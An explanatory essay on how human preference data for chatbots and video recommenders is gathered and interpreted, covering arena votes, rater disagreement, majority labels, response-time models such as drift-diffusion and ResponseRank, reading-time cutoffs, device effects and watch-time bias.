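compar:IA is a chatbot arena run by the French government. A visitor types any prompt, reads two answers side by side and can vote for one, after which the site names the models. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026), in *compar:IA*, report over 250,000 votes and 600,000 prompts between October 2024 and 7 February 2026. About 89% of the data is in French, which is scarce in other public preference datasets.

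Visitors to the site need no account and receive no pay, ranking or badge. Termignon and colleagues take this as a sign that the votes reflect spontaneous interest. That inference is reasonable for people who find the site themselves, but a student completing an exercise may vote simply to reach the next page. Schools and universities use the site widely, and more than 1.5 million students were expected to use it in 2026 through a national digital skills programme.

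The site collects no demographic information, so analysts can't tell whether students, retired people or programmers produced a result, or reweight the votes to match the French population. It keeps only short-term session identifiers, which also makes it hard to tell whether one person has voted many times.

The prompts are a selective sample too. Science, technology and education account for 32% of the topics assigned to them. Visitors know that the site may publish what they write, so they tend to avoid confidential work questions. Software then removes the roughly 5% of conversations that seem to contain personal information, which probably leaves fewer questions about people's own health or legal troubles. Some visitors write short prompts to test the models instead of bringing a task they need to complete.

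Even 250,000 votes leave few for each pair when there are many models. The site had 104 models available in February 2026, which makes 5,356 possible pairs. An even split would give each pair about 47 votes, and chance would typically move a 50% win rate by 7 percentage points. The Bradley–Terry model, which the site uses for its leaderboard, helps by combining evidence across pairs, but it assumes that a model's strength is the same whatever people ask.

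### Sincere choices, skewed scores

The choice of which pairs to compare can distort scores even if every rater is honest. Suppose one contributor compares three excellent videos that should score 5, 4 and 3, and another compares three poor ones that should score −3, −4 and −5. Comparisons show only the differences between videos, so software that centres each person's scores on zero gives both sets 1, 0 and −1. If it pools these scores without adjustment, the best of the poor videos ranks above the worst of the excellent ones. Tournesol's rescaling can fix this when contributors have enough videos in common.

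It can't correct for missing critics. Suppose half of all viewers enjoy mathematics videos and half don't. Everyone scores a certain news video at 0, while the first half scores a certain mathematics video at 1 and the second half scores it at −1. If everyone compared the two videos, the mathematics video would win 73% of the time among its fans and 27% among everyone else, or 50% overall. Now suppose only the fans watch both videos, which a fair comparison requires. The mathematics video then wins 73% of the time and gets a score of 1.

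If a cooking video has its own fans and critics in the same proportions, it will also score 1, and both will rank above the news video. A recommender that used these scores would recommend specialist videos to people who don't want them. To avoid this, the platform would have to ask some randomly chosen people to watch and compare videos they would not have picked.

Visitors to chatbot arenas write their own prompts, and the site chooses which models answer, often at random. A model's win rate therefore applies only to the mix of prompts that visitors submit. Suppose model A beats model B on 70% of science questions and 40% of requests for help with letters. If the two kinds of prompt are equally common, A wins 55% of the votes. If only a fifth of prompts are about science and the rest ask for help with letters, A wins 46% and loses to B overall.

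### When raters want different things

Even a representative group of raters comparing well-chosen pairs will often disagree. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two datasets that kept each rater's judgement. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of chatbot answers with four raters each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. They excluded pairs on which every rater's preference was slight, and found that raters favoured different answers on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. On 11% of pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2, each answer had at least one rater who strongly preferred it.

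The researchers then read samples of these pairs and looked for reasons. A pair could have several.

| Likely reason for the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length or level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| What the chatbot said it could do | 4% | 4% |
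| One answer complied and the other refused | 5% | 4% |
| Two different kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Factual or other errors | 14% | 24% |

In one case, a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer was 356 words long and the other was 53. In another case, a user told the chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. In one answer, the chatbot described itself as a robust and scalable server, and in the other, it displayed a prompt and waited for a command. A rater could reasonably prefer either answer, depending on what they thought the user wanted.

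*Diverging Preferences* concludes that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than mistakes. The examples support this, but the percentages are weaker evidence. If four raters had the same preferences but each independently made errors on 12% of pairs, they would still disagree on about 40% of pairs. That is roughly the MultiPref figure, although the comparison is loose because MultiPref also allowed ties.

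Researchers infer the reasons for raters' disagreements by reading the answers afterwards. Two answers nearly always differ in length, so researchers could attribute a disagreement to length even when a rater misclicked. Showing the same pairs to the same raters again would be a stronger test. It would be good to start with pairs where raters strongly preferred opposite answers, because those disagreements are hard to explain as close calls.

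### Differences between groups and countries

If preferences differ between groups, a dataset's results depend on how many people are recruited from each. Prolific's *Product Updates* describes HUMAINE, in which nearly 27,000 people from 22 demographic groups compared 29 chatbots. Age was the largest source of disagreement, but the top models ranked similarly across groups. Prolific sells access to carefully selected participants, so it has a commercial interest in showing that selection matters.

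Even the demographic trait that divides raters most may explain little of the disagreement between individuals. Suppose 65% of younger raters and 45% of older ones prefer a chatty answer. Two younger raters will agree 54.5% of the time, two older ones 50.5%, and one of each 48.5%. The 20-point gap between the groups changes agreement by only a few points because most of the disagreement is within each group. Hiring the right mixture of ages would correct the average preference but wouldn't show what any one user wants.

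Ratings from different countries are hard to compare when people rate different material. In the PRISM dataset, 1,500 people from 75 countries scored chatbot replies in their own conversations, so two countries' scores may differ because people asked about different things, even if they have the same tastes. Raters in Community Alignment, who come from five countries, favour agreeable answers less than raters in Chatbot Arena do. But the two datasets also differ in their prompts and answers, so this difference can't be attributed to nationality.

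The cleanest design would have people in several countries judge translated versions of the same pairs, with some people judging them twice. The repeated judgements would show how much noise to expect, and any difference between countries larger than that noise would have to come from the people or the translation.

### What a majority label discards

Developers often combine several judgements into one label by majority vote, so a three-to-two vote produces the same label as a five-to-nothing vote. Suppose 60% of people prefer a short answer and the developer takes the majority of five random raters for each of many similar pairs. The short answer will win about 68% of the labels. A Bradley–Terry model would learn a score gap of 0.41 from the individual judgements but 0.77, nearly twice as much, from the majority labels.

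A majority label does not record which raters were outvoted. Different raters may be outvoted on each pair, which spreads the losses among them. But if the same 40% always want more detail, a chatbot trained on the majority's choices may never give it to them. The developer can distinguish these cases only by storing every judgement with an anonymous code for the rater.

In principle, training on every judgement should preserve the split between annotators, because the Bradley–Terry model learns smaller score gaps from divided votes. *Diverging Preferences* tested this with reward models trained on MultiPref, measuring how often a pair that strongly divided people had a smaller score gap than a pair that did not. The model trained on majority labels did so 45.8% of the time and the one trained on every judgement 43.8%, against 50% for guessing, so keeping the extra labels was not enough to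 make score gaps identify divisive pairs.

A third model predicted both an average score for each answer and how much raters' scores would vary. Its success rate was 61.5%, which is still modest but suggests that some disagreement is predictable from the text. It predicted individual preferences about as well as the majority model.

Language models that act as judges also tend to pick a winner when people disagree. One judge declared a winner in 73.8% of the MultiPref pairs on which people disagreed and 73.1% of those on which they agreed. When people disagreed about whether a chatbot should comply or refuse, the judge preferred the answer that complied in 68% of pairs and the refusal in 18%. A chatbot designed to refuse whenever a reasonable user might object would therefore lose points for following its developer's policy.

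### Questions with a right answer

Not every disagreement should be reflected in the model. If one rater thinks hot water is safe for wool and another knows that it isn't, a developer measuring accuracy should not preserve both views. Errors contributed to 14% of the disagreements examined in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. In these cases, a rater may have missed the mistake or thought it unimportant.

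When raters judge a factual question, taking the majority answer helps only if most raters are more likely to be right than wrong. With 101 independent raters who are each right 55% of the time, the majority is right about 84% of the time. If each is right only 45% of the time, because of a common misconception, the majority is right about 16% of the time. One specialist who is right 90% of the time would be more accurate than either majority.

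Hoang and colleagues make a similar case for Tournesol. They suggest giving experts more voting rights on subjects such as vaccines and climate change, especially when judging whether a video is reliable. Someone must then decide who counts as an expert, and experts can be wrong too. But equal votes are also risky when a misconception is widespread.

The case for giving experts more weight is much weaker when the question is whether a video "should be largely recommended". An immunologist can tell whether a vaccine video is accurate, but has no special authority on how much attention vaccines deserve compared with music or local news. Because Tournesol has a separate reliability criterion, it could give experts more weight on accuracy while counting everyone equally on what should be recommended. A chatbot developer could do the same by asking specialists which answers are correct and users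 which correct answer they prefer.

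## What response time says about a judgement

Two raters who choose the same answer produce identical labels, even if one decided in three seconds and the other deliberated for a minute. Labelling software can easily record response times. In psychology experiments, people tend to choose faster when they strongly prefer one option, so response time might indicate the strength of a preference, which the choice alone doesn't show. It might also help identify raters who clicked without reading. These two uses conflict, because a fast answer could come from either a strong preference or a careless rater.

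### Evidence that builds up until the rater decides

Most methods that learn from response times rely on the drift-diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff introduced in 1978. It describes a decision as a running total of evidence:

1. The total starts at zero when the rater begins to weigh item A against item B.
2. It drifts towards the better item at a steady rate r, which is the difference between the rater's scores for A and B.
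3. Random fluctuations push it up and down along the way.
4. The rater chooses A if the total reaches +1 and B if it reaches −1. These limits are called barriers, and the time taken to reach one is the decision time.

Choices are quick and consistent when r is large, because the drift carries the total almost straight to a barrier. As r gets close to zero, the fluctuations mostly determine which barrier the total reaches, so choices become slow and nearly random.

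Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use two formulas that follow from this model:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2r))

mean decision time = tanh(r) / r

Here tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, which rises from 0 towards 1 as r grows. The choice formula is the Bradley–Terry model with a score gap of 2r.

| r | Chance of choosing A | Mean decision time |
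|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.48 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 |

Raising r from 2 to 4 hardly changes the choices but roughly halves the decision time. If 20 people judge a pair with r = 2, there is about a 70% chance that they will all choose the same item, and their choices will then look just like those for a pair with r = 4. Their average decision time will usually be within about 0.07 of 0.48, which is easy to tell apart from the average of 0.25 for r = 4.

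The two formulas combine neatly. If a choice of A counts as +1 and a choice of B as −1, the average choice is tanh(r), so

r = average choice / average decision time

When A wins 73% of the time, the average choice is 0.73 − 0.27 = 0.46, and dividing it by the average response time of 0.92 gives r = 0.5. When A wins 98% of the time, r = 0.96 / 0.48 = 2.

A single response time is much weaker evidence than an average. At r = 0.5, individual times have a mean of 0.92 and a standard deviation of 0.74, so many decisions on close pairs are faster than a typical decision on an easy pair.

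The model also implies that, on a given pair, a rater's fast answers are no more likely to be right than their slow ones, because choice and time are independent once r and the barriers are fixed. Fast answers are more accurate overall only because more of them come from easy pairs, so filtering out slow labels favours easy pairs.

### Cautious raters and reading time

Raters with the same preference can take very different amounts of time to decide. A cautious rater needs more evidence, which the model represents by moving the barriers further apart. If r stays at 0.5 and the barriers move to +2 and −2, the mean decision time rises from 0.92 to 3.0, and the rater picks the better item 88% of the time instead of 73%.

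The recorded time also includes the time spent reading the items and clicking, which researchers call non-decision time. Sawarni and colleagues note that studies of images often treat it as constant, but that for language it may depend on the text. A person comparing two snacks needs only a glance before the evidence starts to build up, while one comparing two long chatbot answers may spend most of the recorded time reading.

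### Finding the best item with fewer questions

*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) used the ratio of choice to time in bandit problems, in which a system decides which question to ask next and tries to find the best item within a time limit. One example is an online shop that recommends products one at a time. Most users skip most products, so a skip alone doesn't show whether someone disliked a product or nearly bought it, but a slow skip suggests they nearly bought it.

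For each pair of items, A and B, the method subtracts the number of times the user chose B from the number of times they chose A, then divides by the total decision time. If the user chooses A nine times out of ten and the ten decisions take 8 units of time in total, the estimate is (9 − 1) / 8 = 1. The method then fits a linear regression that predicts these estimates from the items' features, so it can also score items that the user hasn't compared.

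The researchers tested the method with three datasets of real people's choices and response times. They fitted a drift-diffusion model to each participant, then used the fitted models to simulate answers to new questions. In all three datasets, using decision times along with choices identified the best item more often than using choices alone. Because the simulated participants followed the drift-diffusion model exactly, this is good evidence that the method works when the model is right, but little evidence of how it works with distracted raters. The paper acknowledges that response times may be unreliable in crowdsourcing, where people's focus varies.

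### A loss that tolerates poor estimates of time

A bandit system can ask about the same pair repeatedly and average the times. Most reward-model datasets have only one or a few labels per pair, so Sawarni and colleagues train a second model to predict the average decision time for each pair. If Y is the choice (+1 or −1) and t is the predicted time, the simplest loss is

(Y − r × t)²

The best r under this loss is the average choice divided by t, so an error in t causes an error in r. If the true r is 2 and the true mean time is 0.48, the average choice is 0.96. If the second model predicts a mean time of 0.6, the estimate of r is 0.96 / 0.6 = 1.6, which is 20% too low.

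Their improved loss adds a correction that uses the actual decision time T and a rough first guess at r, which comes from ordinary training on choices:

(Y − (T − t) × guess − r × t)²

If t is too high, actual times will on average fall below it, and the middle term compensates. Working through the algebra for a single pair, the remaining error is

error in r = (t − true mean time) × (true r − guess) / t

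apart from its sign. Because the two errors are multiplied together, the result is accurate if either one is small. With a predicted time of 0.6 and a first guess of 1.7, the estimate comes out at 1.94, only 3% too low. Statisticians call a loss with this property Neyman-orthogonal.

Response times can help most when preferences are strong. By the paper's large-sample formulas, a label with a response time is worth about 1.2 labels without one at r = 0.5 and about 7 at r = 2.

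The loss is protected against errors in the predicted average, but the algebra suggests that it isn't protected against reading time left in the records, although Sawarni and colleagues argue that it is. If every recorded time includes an extra 0.5 units of reading, the second model learns to predict those 0.5 units as well. They then cancel out of T − t, so the correction doesn't remove their effect. An r of 2 shrinks to 0.96 / 0.98 = 0.98, and an r of 0.5 shrinks to 0.32.

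The preferences stay in the same order if reading time is the same for every pair. This fits the bandit simulations, where using total response time instead of decision time made little difference to finding the best item. But unequal reading times can change the order. If a pair of long answers takes 3 units to read and a pair of short ones takes almost none, a strong preference between the long answers (r = 2) gets an estimate of 0.28, well below the estimate for a mild preference between the short ones (r = 0.5).

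Sawarni and colleagues simulated every response time in their experiments. Two sets of experiments also used artificial items and scores. A third used real prompts and images from Pick-a-Pic, a text-to-image dataset of about 500,000 examples, but not its human choices. PickScore, a model that scores images, supplied the "true" scores, and a drift-diffusion simulation used them to generate choices and response times.

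The new loss beat training on choices alone in all three settings, but the size of the gain depended on the measure. In one simulation with 2,000 training pairs and 11 barrier heights, it cut the squared error in the scores by 29% to 50%. The score lost by picking the worse item fell by only 14% to 20%, and the simple loss did nearly as well on that measure. Response times may therefore help more with learning how much better an item is than with learning which item is better.

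### When strong minorities answer quickly

Response times could also help when raters want different things. Suppose 70% of people mildly prefer answer A (r = 0.5) and 30% strongly prefer B (r = −2). A wins about 52% of the votes, but the average preference is 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 2 = −0.25, which favours B. The choices alone don't show this, but the response times give a clue, because votes for B are faster on average (0.65 units, compared with 0.92 for A).

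Dividing the average choice by the average time doesn't solve the problem, because that formula assumes everyone has the same r. Here it gives 0.04, which still favours A. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) derives a weight for each vote that recovers the true average, even if every rater is anonymous and votes only once. With barriers at +1 and −1, a vote cast after a quarter of a unit of time has a weight of about 3. The weight falls to 1 at half a unit, 0.16 at one unit and almost zero at two.

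This makes the method very sensitive to raters who don't read the answers. Suppose opinion on two answers is evenly balanced, but 5% of raters just pick the longer one after a quarter of a unit of time. In an ordinary count, the longer answer gets 52.5% of the votes. With time weights, the estimated average preference is about 0.05 × 3 = 0.15, which corresponds to a win rate of 57%. The method also estimates the barrier height mainly from the fastest choices, so careless clicks could distort that too.

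Another difficulty is the assumption that all raters have the same barriers. If they don't, raters who deliberate by habit have less influence than those who decide quickly, even when their preferences are equally strong.

Echenique and colleagues tested the method on simulated data and on a dataset of real choices between smaller payments soon and larger ones later. It did better than using choices alone, which left a bias that more data could not remove. But choosing between two payments is much quicker and simpler than comparing two pages of text. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling (2026)* proves that a reward model given a few labels from an unfamiliar kind of rater cannot always adapt to that kind of rater from choices alone, but can if it also has response times. This proof also relies on the drift-diffusion model.

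### Ranking comparisons by speed

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) makes the weaker assumption that when one rater judges two pairs of similar length, the faster choice probably reflects the stronger preference. The method doesn't convert seconds into scores.

The software first groups comparisons by rater and text length, then ranks those in each group from fastest to slowest. During training, the reward model tries to reproduce these rankings as well as the choices. Suppose a rater makes one fast choice and one slow one, and the model currently gives the chosen items leads of s_fast and s_slow. The loss is

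−ln[exp(s_fast) / (exp(s_fast) + exp(s_slow) + 1)] − ln[exp(s_slow) / (exp(s_slow) + 1)]

If the fast choice has a lead of 1.5 and the slow one 0.5, the loss is 0.94. If the leads are swapped, the loss is 1.67. Training therefore widens the lead for the fast choice relative to the slow one. For a group with only one comparison, the formula reduces to the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, so labels without response times can go into the same training run.

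Because only the order of response times matters, a rater who leaves for lunch halfway through a comparison does limited damage. That comparison ranks last in its group, just as it would if it had taken a few seconds longer than the rest.

In simulations with 50 training comparisons, ResponseRank matched the ordinary Bradley–Terry model with 61% to 83% of the data. The gain was smallest in the most realistic of the three simulations, where the choices and response times came from a drift-diffusion model. In that simulation, accuracy on new pairs rose from 76.3% to 77.7%.

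Misleading response times lowered accuracy much more than informative ones raised it. In the same drift-diffusion simulation, accuracy fell to 69.9% when the method ranked all raters together despite large differences in their speed, and to 67.2% when Kaufmann and colleagues shuffled the times at random.

### A test with real response times

Kaufmann and colleagues then trained reward models on MultiPref, the dataset with four raters for each pair of chatbot answers. It records how long each rater spent on each pair. They used one randomly chosen judgement per pair and tried several ways of ranking the comparisons by strength. The table shows the models' scores on RewardBench 2, a test of how well reward models pick out good answers, averaged over 30 training runs.

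| How the method ranked preference strength | Score on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|
| No ranking (ordinary Bradley–Terry) | 52.6 |
| Response time | 47.2 |
| Random order | 47.7 |
| Whether the rater called the preference clear or slight | 53.2 |
| Agreement among the four raters | 55.6 |

Ranking by response time did no better than ranking at random, and both were about 5 points worse than ignoring strength. Agreement between raters added 3.0 points. With agreement, the method also needed about 30% fewer pairs to match the ordinary model, but this didn't save labour because measuring agreement took four judgements per pair, while the ordinary model used one.

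The most likely explanation is that MultiPref's recorded times include more than choosing an answer. Raters also said how strong their preference was, compared the answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and justified their judgements. A rater with a strong preference may have more to write about it, which would lengthen the recorded time even if the choice itself was quick.

For a typical rater, time also correlated more closely with the length of the text (0.47) than with strength, measured by how far the four raters agreed (−0.08). Among texts of similar length, the correlation with agreement weakened to −0.05. If time and agreement followed bell curves, a correlation of −0.08 would mean that the faster of two judgements had the higher agreement about 53% of the time.

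Agreement between people is an imperfect measure of how strongly any one of them prefers an answer, because someone can feel strongly about an answer even when everyone else is divided on it. But the benchmark scores don't depend on agreement, and they support the same conclusion.

| Test | Choices | Response times | Did times help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* | Simulated from models of real people | Simulated from models of real people | Yes |
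| Sawarni and colleagues, images | Simulated | Simulated | Yes |
| Echenique and colleagues, payments | Real | Real | Yes |
| Kaufmann and colleagues, artificial items | Simulated | Simulated | Yes |
| Kaufmann and colleagues, chatbot answers | Real | Real, but covering the whole form | No |

The MultiPref result is strong evidence against using total time on a long labelling form to measure preference strength. It is only weak evidence about the time between finishing reading and clicking, because MultiPref did not record that separately. Echenique and colleagues write that standard datasets for training chatbots don't yet log response times, so there has been little opportunity for a cleaner test.

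### What a fast or slow answer can mean

A rater may answer in four seconds because one reply is plainly wrong, because they read neither reply, or because they used a shortcut such as picking the longer one. In that last case, their speed makes a bias look like a strong preference.

Slow answers are just as ambiguous. The items may be nearly equal, or the text may be long. The rater may have answered the door, or may be using a slow device. More information can separate some of these explanations:

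| Possible explanation | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Fast because the preference is clear | The rater repeats the choice later, and does well on other pairs with known answers |
| Fast because the rater didn't read | Choices on pairs with known answers are close to random |
| Fast because the rater used a shortcut | The rater gets known pairs wrong when the shortcut points to the worse item |
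| Slow because the items are close | The rater often reverses the choice in a retest |
| Slow because the text is long | The same rater's times rise with word count |
| Slow because of an interruption | The page was in the background, or there was a long gap without scrolling |
| Slow because the rater is cautious | The rater is slow on easy pairs too, and usually right |

Annotators also get faster with practice. In a study of Setswana tweets by Abdulmumin and colleagues, the median time between labels fell from about 20 seconds in the training batch to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch. But the times were almost identical for tweets on which all three students agreed and tweets for which each chose a different label. Removing the fastest labels would have removed mostly later work without singling out the disputed tweets. These were sentiment labels on short texts, and the times include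 any breaks, so response time could tell us more about long comparisons.

Response time is also harder to interpret in recommender data. A Tournesol contributor can compare two videos straight after watching them or several days later. Five seconds is plenty of time to compare two videos they remember well, but far too little if they have seen neither. And setting Tournesol's slider precisely takes longer than clicking a button.

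Tournesol's slider allows a direct test of whether response speed reflects preference strength. Tournesol could take comparisons between videos a contributor has already watched and check whether that contributor moves the slider further when answering faster. Analysing each contributor separately would remove differences between contributors in general speed and slider habits, but the analysis would still need to account for the effects of practice.

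### Recording the right interval

The MultiPref test suggests that recording only the total time per form is not enough. Labelling software should record when both items finish loading, when the rater reaches the end of each text, when they first click a choice, and when they submit the form. It should also log any changes to the choice and any period when the page is in the background. Questions about preference strength or reasons should come on a later screen, so that the time spent answering them isn't counted as time spent choosing.

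These timestamps still don't isolate the decision, because people form opinions while they read, and many will settle on a winner before they finish the second answer. Subtracting an estimated reading time from the total therefore gives only a rough measure of decision time. It's safest to store the raw timestamps with the word counts and an anonymous rater code, so that analysts can try different corrections later.

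### Setting a minimum reading time

A minimum time should depend on the length of the items and be well below the normal reading time, because some people read faster and some answers are obviously bad from the first line. Two answers totalling 350 words take about 84 seconds to read at 250 words a minute, and 21 seconds at 1,000 words a minute, which is too fast for almost anyone to read properly. A label given in less than 21 seconds is worth checking, but it could still be right.

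Pairs with known answers can show where to set a cutoff for response time. *Just Put a Human in the Loop? (2025)* tested crowdworkers' understanding with four questions on which earlier annotators had almost all agreed. In one of its two collections of texts, 13 or 14 of 15 annotators had given the same answer. A developer could pick pairs on which careful raters were nearly unanimous, mix them into the ordinary work and measure how accuracy on them changes with response time.

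*How Humans Help LLMs (2025)* provides a simple way to interpret the results. It assumes that a rater either treats a pair carefully or chooses at random. If careful raters get 98% of the known pairs right and random ones get 50%, then

share judged carefully = (accuracy − 0.50) / 0.48

Suppose a developer finds the following results:

| Reading speed implied by the response time | Accuracy on known pairs | Share judged carefully |
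|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 words a minute | 55% | 10% |
| 500 to 1,000 words a minute | 80% | 63% |
| Under 500 words a minute | 95% | 94% |

Discarding judgements made at more than 1,000 words a minute would lose few careful ones. Lowering the cut-off to 500 would also discard the middle group, in which nearly two-thirds of the judgements are careful.

The test needs plenty of known pairs. Someone who guesses will get four out of four right one time in 16, and even with 50 answers in a speed band, the margin of error can be as high as 14 percentage points. The better answer should be the shorter one in about half of the known pairs, or raters who always choose the longer one will pass. Known pairs also tend to be easy. A rater can spot in seconds that hot water will ruin a jumper, but may need minutes to find a mistake in a calculation, so a minimum response time based on easy pairs will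 be too lenient for hard ones.

Even a well-chosen filter can improve accuracy less than expected. Suppose careful raters are right 80% of the time and produce 90% of the labels, while the other 10% are random, so overall accuracy is 77%. A filter that removes four-fifths of the random labels and a twentieth of the careful ones raises accuracy to 79.3% if the careful labels it removes are as accurate as the rest. But those labels will mostly be quick choices on easy pairs. If 98% of them are right, accuracy rises only to 78.4%. The remaining data also have a larger share of close calls, so a model trained on them may underestimate how strongly people prefer the better item.

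Raters may also adapt to the rule. *How Humans Help LLMs* points out that annotators can adjust how much care they take based on how a developer checks their work. If the button stays locked for 21 seconds, someone who doesn't want to read can look at their phone until it unlocks. Their label will be no better, and their response time will no longer reveal that they didn't read. It's better to leave the button unlocked, flag very fast labels without deleting them, and judge each rater on their accuracy across many pairs with known answers.

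## Device, viewing behaviour and other records of how a judgement was made

Besides response time, software can log other contextual metadata, such as the rater's device, how much of each item they saw, and how they moved the controls. These records can show whether the rater was in a position to judge, but not whether the choice was right. Most of them have both an innocent and a worrying explanation. For example, a vote cast in three seconds may be careless, or the rater may have just finished watching both videos.

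### Phones, desktops and sound

Some differences between items are hard to see on a small screen. To measure this, Safonov and Vatolin (2026), in *Learning Flexible Generalization in Video Quality Assessment*, had nearly 10,000 crowdworkers compare compressed versions of the same videos on their own Android devices. An app played two versions one after the other in full screen, and participants chose the one that looked better or declared a tie. The app also logged the device model, screen size, brightness and surrounding light. The study collected about 250,000 votes on more than 300 device models.

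Safonov and Vatolin then computed Bradley–Terry scores separately for small, medium and large screens. The larger the screen, the more closely the scores matched those from desktop monitors. Scores from LCD screens also matched the desktop scores better than scores from LED screens did, perhaps because most desktop monitors are LCDs. If the larger devices more often had LCDs, display type would account for some of the apparent effect of size.

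If someone compares two versions on a phone and sees no difference, their vote is correct for phone viewing. It is an error only if the developer wants to know how the versions look on a television.

Safonov and Vatolin also trained small neural networks to adjust automatic quality scores for the viewing conditions. Agreement with people's votes usually improved, even on phone models absent from the training data. For one widely used score and one phone, the rank correlation rose from 0.51 to 0.60. These gains are hard to explain as a correction for the device, because people watched both videos in a pair under much the same conditions. Each network received only those conditions and one quality number per video, so it could change the order of a pair only by scoring the video with the higher quality number below the other.

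Other researchers restrict the viewing conditions instead. *Subjective Quality Assessment of Compressed Tone-Mapped High Dynamic Range Videos* (2024) describes a crowdsourced study that detected and rejected workers on phones and tablets. *A crowdsourcing approach to video quality assessment* (2022) checked how far people sat from their screens. Ratings from those who passed matched laboratory scores significantly better than ratings from those who failed. Distance may not fully explain the difference, because people who follow seating instructions may also pay more attention to the videos.

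These experiments concern picture quality, so they are only indirect evidence about how people judge which video to recommend or which chatbot answer is more helpful. Wu allowed only desktop users into the choice-blindness experiment, to make sure they had enough screen space. Participants missed 91% of swaps, but we can't tell from this experiment whether phone users would miss more.

Raters may judge text differently on a phone than on a desktop. Two 300-word answers fit side by side on a desktop monitor. A phone that shows 100 words at a time stacks them over six screens, so the rater compares the second answer with a memory of the first. The first answer is also at the top on a phone rather than on the left, so a dataset that mixes phones and desktops may mix two different position effects. To measure the effect of the device itself, researchers would have to assign people to phones or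 desktops at random, because people who choose to work on a phone may differ in age or in how much time they have.

A contributor who watched a concert with the phone muted is poorly placed to judge it, but one who watched a muted lecture with subtitles may have missed very little. Even when the sound was on, a volume log doesn't show whether the contributor listened or left the room.

### Did the rater see both videos?

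The most useful viewing record is how much of each video the rater played, counting repeated passages once. It should include the date of viewing, since the rater may be voting from a year-old memory. Playing a video doesn't prove that the rater watched it, but a rater who played only the first minute can't have judged the rest from that viewing.

Discarding votes from people who didn't finish both videos can make a bad video look better than it is, since people often stop watching because a video is bad. Suppose 100 people start a misleading video. Sixty of them spot a false claim in the first minute, stop watching and would vote against it. Of the 40 who finish, 30 would vote for it. Counting only those who finished raises the video's support from 30% to 75%.

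How the video reached the rater also matters, because someone who searched for it already wanted it, while someone who got it from a recommender may only have accepted what it offered. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), an experiment at Netflix, sorts plays into those that came from recommendations, manual search, continuation of an earlier play and a saved list. For this analysis it counts only the first play in each session, which keeps automatic continuation out of the results. A preference dataset could use the same categories.

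### What watch time measures

Platforms record watch time on every view, so they can easily use it instead of asking people what they prefer. But Chang, Montazer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mend the Measurement Gap* that watch time is ambiguous. A long watch may reflect enjoyment or passive viewing, and a short one may mean that the viewer disliked the video, got what they wanted quickly, or was skipping ahead in search of something else.

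Video length also biases watch time as a measure of interest. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering User Interest from Biased and Noised Watch Time in Video Recommendation*, examined data from the Chinese video app Kuaishou. When users liked, shared or commented on a video, their average watch time rose with its length. Users also spent time on videos they marked as disliked, presumably because people need a while to realise that they aren't interested, and this time rose with length too.

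Zhao and colleagues combine these effects in one formula:

expected watch time = p × w₁ + (1 − p) × w₀

Here p is the chance that the viewer is interested, and w₁ and w₀ are the average times that interested and uninterested viewers, respectively, spend on videos of that length. The invented figures below show why neither watch time nor the share of the video watched reliably measures interest.

| | 20-second video | 120-second video |
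|---|---|---|
| Average time if interested (w₁) | 18 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Average time if not interested (w₀) | 6 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Expected time when p is 0.5 | 12 seconds | 36 seconds |
| Share of the video watched | 60% | 30% |

The viewer is equally likely to be interested in either video, but the long one scores three times as high on watch time and the short one scores twice as high on the share watched. Rearranging the formula gives p = (watch time − w₀) / (w₁ − w₀), which correctly returns 0.5 for both.

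w₁ and w₀ are unknown because nobody records interest directly. Zhao and colleagues estimate them by fitting two overlapping bell curves to the watch times for videos of each length. This method treats the shorter group of watch times as showing a lack of interest, although some of those viewers may have found their answer quickly.

Other methods compare each view with what is normal. *Relative Advantage Debiasing for Watch-Time Prediction in Short-Video Recommendation* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2025) converts watch time into a rank among views by similar users and of similar videos. Thirty seconds counts for more from someone who usually leaves after five. Chang and colleagues first predict behaviour from video length, the session and the user's habits, then treat the difference between actual and predicted behaviour as a sign of how the viewer responded to that video. In live tests on YouTube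 Shorts, their model raised the main measure of viewer enjoyment by 2.67%.

That is decent evidence that the correction helps on average, but corrections of this kind can remove too much. If people do enjoy longer videos more, a model that attributes every effect of length to bias will remove some genuine preference.

Autoplay changes watch time even when the videos stay the same. In *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024), an experiment with 76 US Netflix users, turning autoplay off significantly reduced key viewing metrics. According to UChicago News' *UChicago scientists study the hidden cost of Netflix’s autoplay*, the participants were moderate to heavy users, so the effect on occasional viewers may differ. A viewing log should record whether the person pressed play or the next video started by itself.

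Watch time also depends on exposure, because people can only watch what a platform shows them. *Simulating User Watch-Time to Investigate Bias in YouTube Shorts Recommendations* (2025) used automated viewers that stayed longer on videos about chosen political topics. Differences of 3 to 60 seconds in watch time led to large and lasting changes in recommendations, although the effect was much smaller for narrow topics. A few idle seconds on a video can therefore affect which videos can collect watch time later.

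### When behaviour and stated preference diverge

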